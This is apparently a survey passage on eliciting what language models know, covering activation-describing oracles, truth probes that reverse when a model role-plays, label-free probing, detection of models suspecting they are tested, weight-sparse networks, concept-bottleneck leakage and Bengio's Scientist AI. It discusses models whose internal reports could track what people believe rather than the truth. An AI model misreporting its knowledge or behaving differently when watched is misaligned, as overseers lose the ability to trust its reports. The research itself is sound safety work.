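The descriptions have some connection to what the model does. Before a Claude model wrote the second line of a couplet, a description generated from its activations mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the description's words about rabbits with words about mice, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

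The method also shares the contest entry's bias towards whatever varies most, so information about a missing diamond could lie in the 20–40% of the variance that the descriptions miss. The descriptions contain false details that fit the theme, such as the name of a king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Details that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. A reporter that invents details to fit the theme is a poor guide to whether a diamond has been stolen, because the theme is "a safe diamond in a vault" and the theft changes only a detail.

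### Truth directions that reverse

The quirky-model results suggest that a direction for truth can survive a change of speaker. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found cases where it doesn't. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, followed each by both possible answers, and trained a linear probe to give the factual answer a higher score. They then repeated the questions at different points in a conversation and measured

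margin = sum over questions of (score of factual answer − score of false answer)

A positive margin means that the probe still puts the facts on the right side.

In the first experiment, a user announced that it was "opposite day", and after a few examples the margin became negative. This might just mean that the probe had learned "the answer the model should give" rather than "the true answer". So Lampinen and colleagues trained new probes on opposite-day prompts as well, which forced the probes to find a direction that stayed the same when the desired answer changed.

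The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model plays a character who describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about chakras but stayed positive for basic science. Likewise, the model's accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect, though the right answers there are more open to dispute.

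When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The margin changed much less after a story that was clearly science fiction. Lampinen and colleagues think this fits role play better than a change in the model's beliefs. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, so the problem may get worse as models get larger.

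Prompt wording can also make a probe fail. Mallen and colleagues replaced their usual prompt format with a random choice among ten or more. On one model, the probes trained with labels recovered about as much of the gap on average as before. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1. On the same model, it went from recovering 67% of the gap to recovering none. It recovered 52% when every prompt ended with the same question about whether the statement was correct.

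### Superposition, context or no settled belief?

Superposition is a poor explanation for the reversals. Suppose the conversation adds a fixed vector c to the activations, and c overlaps with the probe's direction w. The scores of the factual and false answers both change by w·c, so the margin between them stays the same. The conversation can reverse the margin only if it changes the two scores by different amounts.

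A mixture of two variables would do that. For example, the probe's score could rise by 1 if an answer is true and fall by 1 if it is false, then rise by 2 if the answer fits what the current speaker would say and fall by 2 if it doesn't. When the speaker is truthful, the factual answer would score 3 and the false one −3. When the speaker is the chakra character, the factual answer would score −1 and the false one 1. The model would still represent the truth, but the probe would report the speaker's opinion. Training on opposite day removes this confusion only for speakers who behave as they do on opposite day.

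Alternatively, the model may store truth along a different direction in each kind of conversation, or it may represent only what the current speaker would say. It would help to train a new probe on correctly labelled questions from the conversation and test it on other questions there. Failure would be some evidence that there is no settled belief to report. If the probe succeeded, the information would be present, but only an intervention could show that the model uses it. The last-layer result for Bob's prompts is a success of this kind, so the failure there came from choosing the wrong direction, not from missing information.

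Superposition is a more plausible explanation for what happens when propositional probes are applied to a text about three people. Swapping still works, so the model distinguishes all three, but the similarity score doesn't clearly separate the second from the third. Feng and colleagues suggest that their subspace may include directions unrelated to binding, or leave out some that matter. Including unrelated directions would be interference in the ordinary sense, and a better method might remove it.

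The boxes are the clearest candidate for a case where the model has no settled record, at least at a single token. The model may still know where an object is by ARC's criteria for knowledge, since it can use earlier tokens to answer. None of these three causes explains text inversion, which comes from what the oracle's training rewards and would happen even if the model had one perfectly clean unit for every fact.

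### Facts that humans cannot check

In all of these experiments, someone knew the answers. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't use questions too hard for human experts, because they would have had no way to grade the answers. Their "hard" questions are hard by measures such as how obscure a city is or how large the numbers in a sum are, but a person with a reference book or a calculator can answer them. A probe for "what a well-informed person would say" would therefore do as well on these tests as a probe for the truth.

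Oracle tests have the same limit. The experimenters chose the secret words and hidden goals, so they could describe them in human terms before the oracle produced any output. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, they had no correct answers to compare with. They could only check that such signs were more common in artificial tests than in real use, and rarer in more realistic tests.

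Sandwiching is a partial substitute, in which people who know less than the model train the reporter and experts who know more than the model grade it. This tests whether a reporter can go beyond the people who labelled its data, but only on subjects where some humans still know more than the model. Methods without labels could in principle train on the questions nobody can answer. But when Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, it recovered 15% of the gap, compared with 54% when they trained it only on Alice's easy ones.

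## Can a predictor be built with explicit variables?

A reporter trained on a finished transformer has to use facts in whatever form the transformer represents them. The predictor could instead be built with explicit variables from the start. Researchers have tried this by setting most of a network's weights to zero and by forcing information through named concepts. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a design in which the variables are written statements.

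All these designs may need much more computation than ordinary training or perform worse, and ARC's standard allows little of either. A variable with a human label may also carry other information or come to mean something different from its label, which would recreate the translation problem inside the model.

### Networks with most weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. At every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

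In these networks, a node is a single neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a coordinate of the residual stream, and an edge is a nonzero weight. Setting most weights to zero discourages distributed representations. A neuron needs 4,096 weights to read a direction spread over 4,096 coordinates, but if only 1 weight in 1,000 remains, it has about four. The network therefore performs better when a fact has its own coordinate. The coordinates are also no longer arbitrary, because rotating the residual stream would make the zero weights nonzero.

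Training rewards only prediction, and researchers work out afterwards what the nodes mean. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues found the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

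Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need far more computation than ARC would accept. Training and running them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. A training run that takes a month for a dense model would take between 8 and 83 years for a sparse one on the same hardware. Better software might reduce this, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks ever to be nearly as efficient as dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers says the method comes at "a terrible cost",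 which they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

Size is also a limit. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Even the sparsest had about 42 million nonzero weights, 10% of the total.

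Gao and colleagues reply that sparse models can help people understand dense ones without replacing them. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for the same circuits in larger dense models. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. Editing a node that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

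A bridge trained only on an important topic such as deception might be feasible to train. But because a bridge is itself a learned translation, it could lose a fact.

### Do the nodes keep their meanings?

Some nodes in the quotation-mark circuit had the same meaning across all the training data, but others didn't. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models.

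Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights, which correspond to the arrows of a Bayes net. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short description of those places. Then they restored the weight only where the description applied, and separately only where it didn't. A description passed only if the first restoration recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, the second recovered at most 25%, and the description applied to no more than half of the text.

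| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, and about a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models passed. But most nonzero weights still have no reliable short description, and the descriptions that pass cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

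The circuits may also be less faithful than they look. The replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the pruning method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. In another circuit, a node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names after pruning removed the other nodes.

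In a third test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the opposite gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost zero. The replication attributes this failure to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

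Even if a node cleanly represented one thing, people would have to name it based on episodes they understood. A node they named "the diamond is gone" might therefore represent only "the diamond is gone by a method people know about".

### Models that pass information through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model fixes the names in advance. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it, the model has two parts:

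ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The encoder g turns an input x into a list of concept values ĉ, and f computes the answer ŷ from that list alone. Each concept value is a node whose meaning comes from training examples in which people labelled both the concepts and the answer.

A concept trained to match labels can still carry other information, which is called leakage. Suppose one concept is "someone is in the vault", and the vault is empty. The encoder could output 0.01 when the camera is intact and 0.02 when someone has tampered with it. Both values mean "no", and the second adds only about 0.01 to the penalty for disagreeing with the label. If tampering happens half the time and the forecast depends on it, this hidden signal can reduce the forecasting loss by up to 0.69.

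*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a real model that classified a person as male partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage like this is hard to notice because it doesn't make the answers worse. One way to detect it is to let the model use only concepts that should be irrelevant and see whether it can still answer.

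One fix is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to f, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding would remove the signal in the vault example and any accuracy that depended on it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that yes-or-no concepts leak less but still leak.

Other designs improve accuracy by giving each concept a richer representation, such as a vector, but this tends to increase leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as the extra information about the answer in the predicted concepts compared with their true values. Leakage was 0.052 for a standard model, 0.098 for one with vectors and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. A fourth design scored only 0.002, but it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore useful only if the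 model relies on its concepts.

Many models also have a bypass that carries unlabelled information around the concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), removing the bypass can make these models substantially less accurate. A video predictor would almost certainly need a bypass, because a list of a hundred yes-or-no concepts can't specify how every shadow in the room will look.

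### A language model with named concepts

The largest example so far is an 8-billion-parameter language model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. The company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a module that forces every prediction through concepts humans can understand. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* counts 33,732 concepts with labels, such as "law" and "humor", and 101,196 without, so three-quarters of the concepts have no human name. The software also lists a small correction term that improves the reconstruction.

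The efficiency penalty looks much smaller than for sparse networks. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The comparison is loose and doesn't include the computation required, but it shows no sign of a hundredfold penalty.

The labels are the weaker part. A forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, describes the model as an ordinary network with something like a sparse autoencoder just before the output. Its author worries that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. Guide Labs can respond that suppressing a concept can remove it from the text, which is evidence that some concepts affect the output. This is weaker evidence about the layers before the module, where the model does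 most of its reasoning.

Forcing a vault predictor's forecast to depend on a named concept favors a concept that tracks the facts. If the value for "the diamond is gone" tracked only what people would believe, it would be less useful whenever later footage depended on where the diamond really was. This advantage disappears if the model also has unnamed concepts, because it could store the real location in one of those and use the named concept for what the labels reward.

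### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced, is closer to a Bayes net. Each variable is a statement that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how the system would work:

1. Software rewrites the training data as statements. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proved results become facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something.
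2. Training adjusts a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability of any statement given any others. It never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.
3. For harder questions, a second model called the Explainer suggests hidden causes, also written as statements. The Predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over the possibilities.
4. Before releasing an answer, the system asks the Predictor whether doing so would make a specified harm more likely. If the added risk is too high, it withholds the answer.

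In the three-variable vault, suppose the question is whether the diamond is gone (G), given that the video shows a diamond (S). The Explainer might suggest the statement "someone has tampered with the camera" (T). A well-trained Predictor would then compute

P(G | S) = P(T | S) × P(G | S, T) + P(not T | S) × P(G | S, not T)

= 4/7 × 1/2 + 3/7 × 0 = 2/7

This is the correct 29%, with the dependence between G and T intact and the reasoning open to inspection.

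The Predictor assigns probabilities to explicit statements using a network that is not itself explicit. A Bayes net stores a table of probabilities for each node, whereas the Predictor computes each entry when queried, using activations that may be as distributed as any transformer's.

The proposal is still a set of requirements. Bengio and colleagues give no finished algorithm for rewriting the data. The research page of LawZero, the organisation developing the system, lists proposals and an experiment on existing language models but no trained Predictor, so there are no measurements of its performance or computing needs. Bengio and colleagues argue, but haven't tested, that the Predictor could in principle match an ordinary language model with the same architecture, data and computation, because the rewritten data still contain everything needed to predict the next word.

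Answers that use the Explainer would also take more computation. If the Explainer generated 20 sets of five statements, the Predictor would have to evaluate 100 statements and then the original question 20 times, for a total of 120 evaluations instead of one.

### What would fix the meaning of a statement?

Whenever the data include someone's claim that X, the Explainer must include "X is true" as a possible hidden cause. This trains the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true, even on subjects where the data contain no direct facts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* presents separating facts from claims as a way to stop the Predictor from telling people what they want to hear.

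But "X is true" could still come to mean something like "a careful person would believe X". Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement has to help explain many kinds of evidence, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. A statement with a strange hidden meaning would explain this evidence less simply, so training should favour the ordinary meaning. They propose testing this with closely matched questions and say that any remaining ambiguity should make the Predictor less certain.

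This reply works better against arbitrary meanings than against ARC's human simulator. The simulator's beliefs are consistent across paraphrases and contradictions, and it can distinguish "someone said X" from "X is true". What people write also depends directly on what they believe, so when their beliefs differ from the facts, the beliefs may explain the text better.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network might have beliefs that it can't express as statements. They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution. Their theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

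P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar losses, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan needs the Predictor to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users, and 1% of Predictors make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

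If the Predictor misread a statement, its errors would not be independent. For example, if it took "the diamond is gone" to mean "a careful person would think the diamond is gone", it would be wrong about every theft that could fool a careful person. Bengio and colleagues say such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, though they expect it to be rare because training does not favour errors for being harmful. But training could favour a human simulator simply because it explains what people write.

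Measurements provide some protection because they enter the data as facts. A reading based on human belief would be wrong wherever people were wrong about something an instrument had recorded. But if every instrument in the vault failed to detect a theft, the data would contain no such record.
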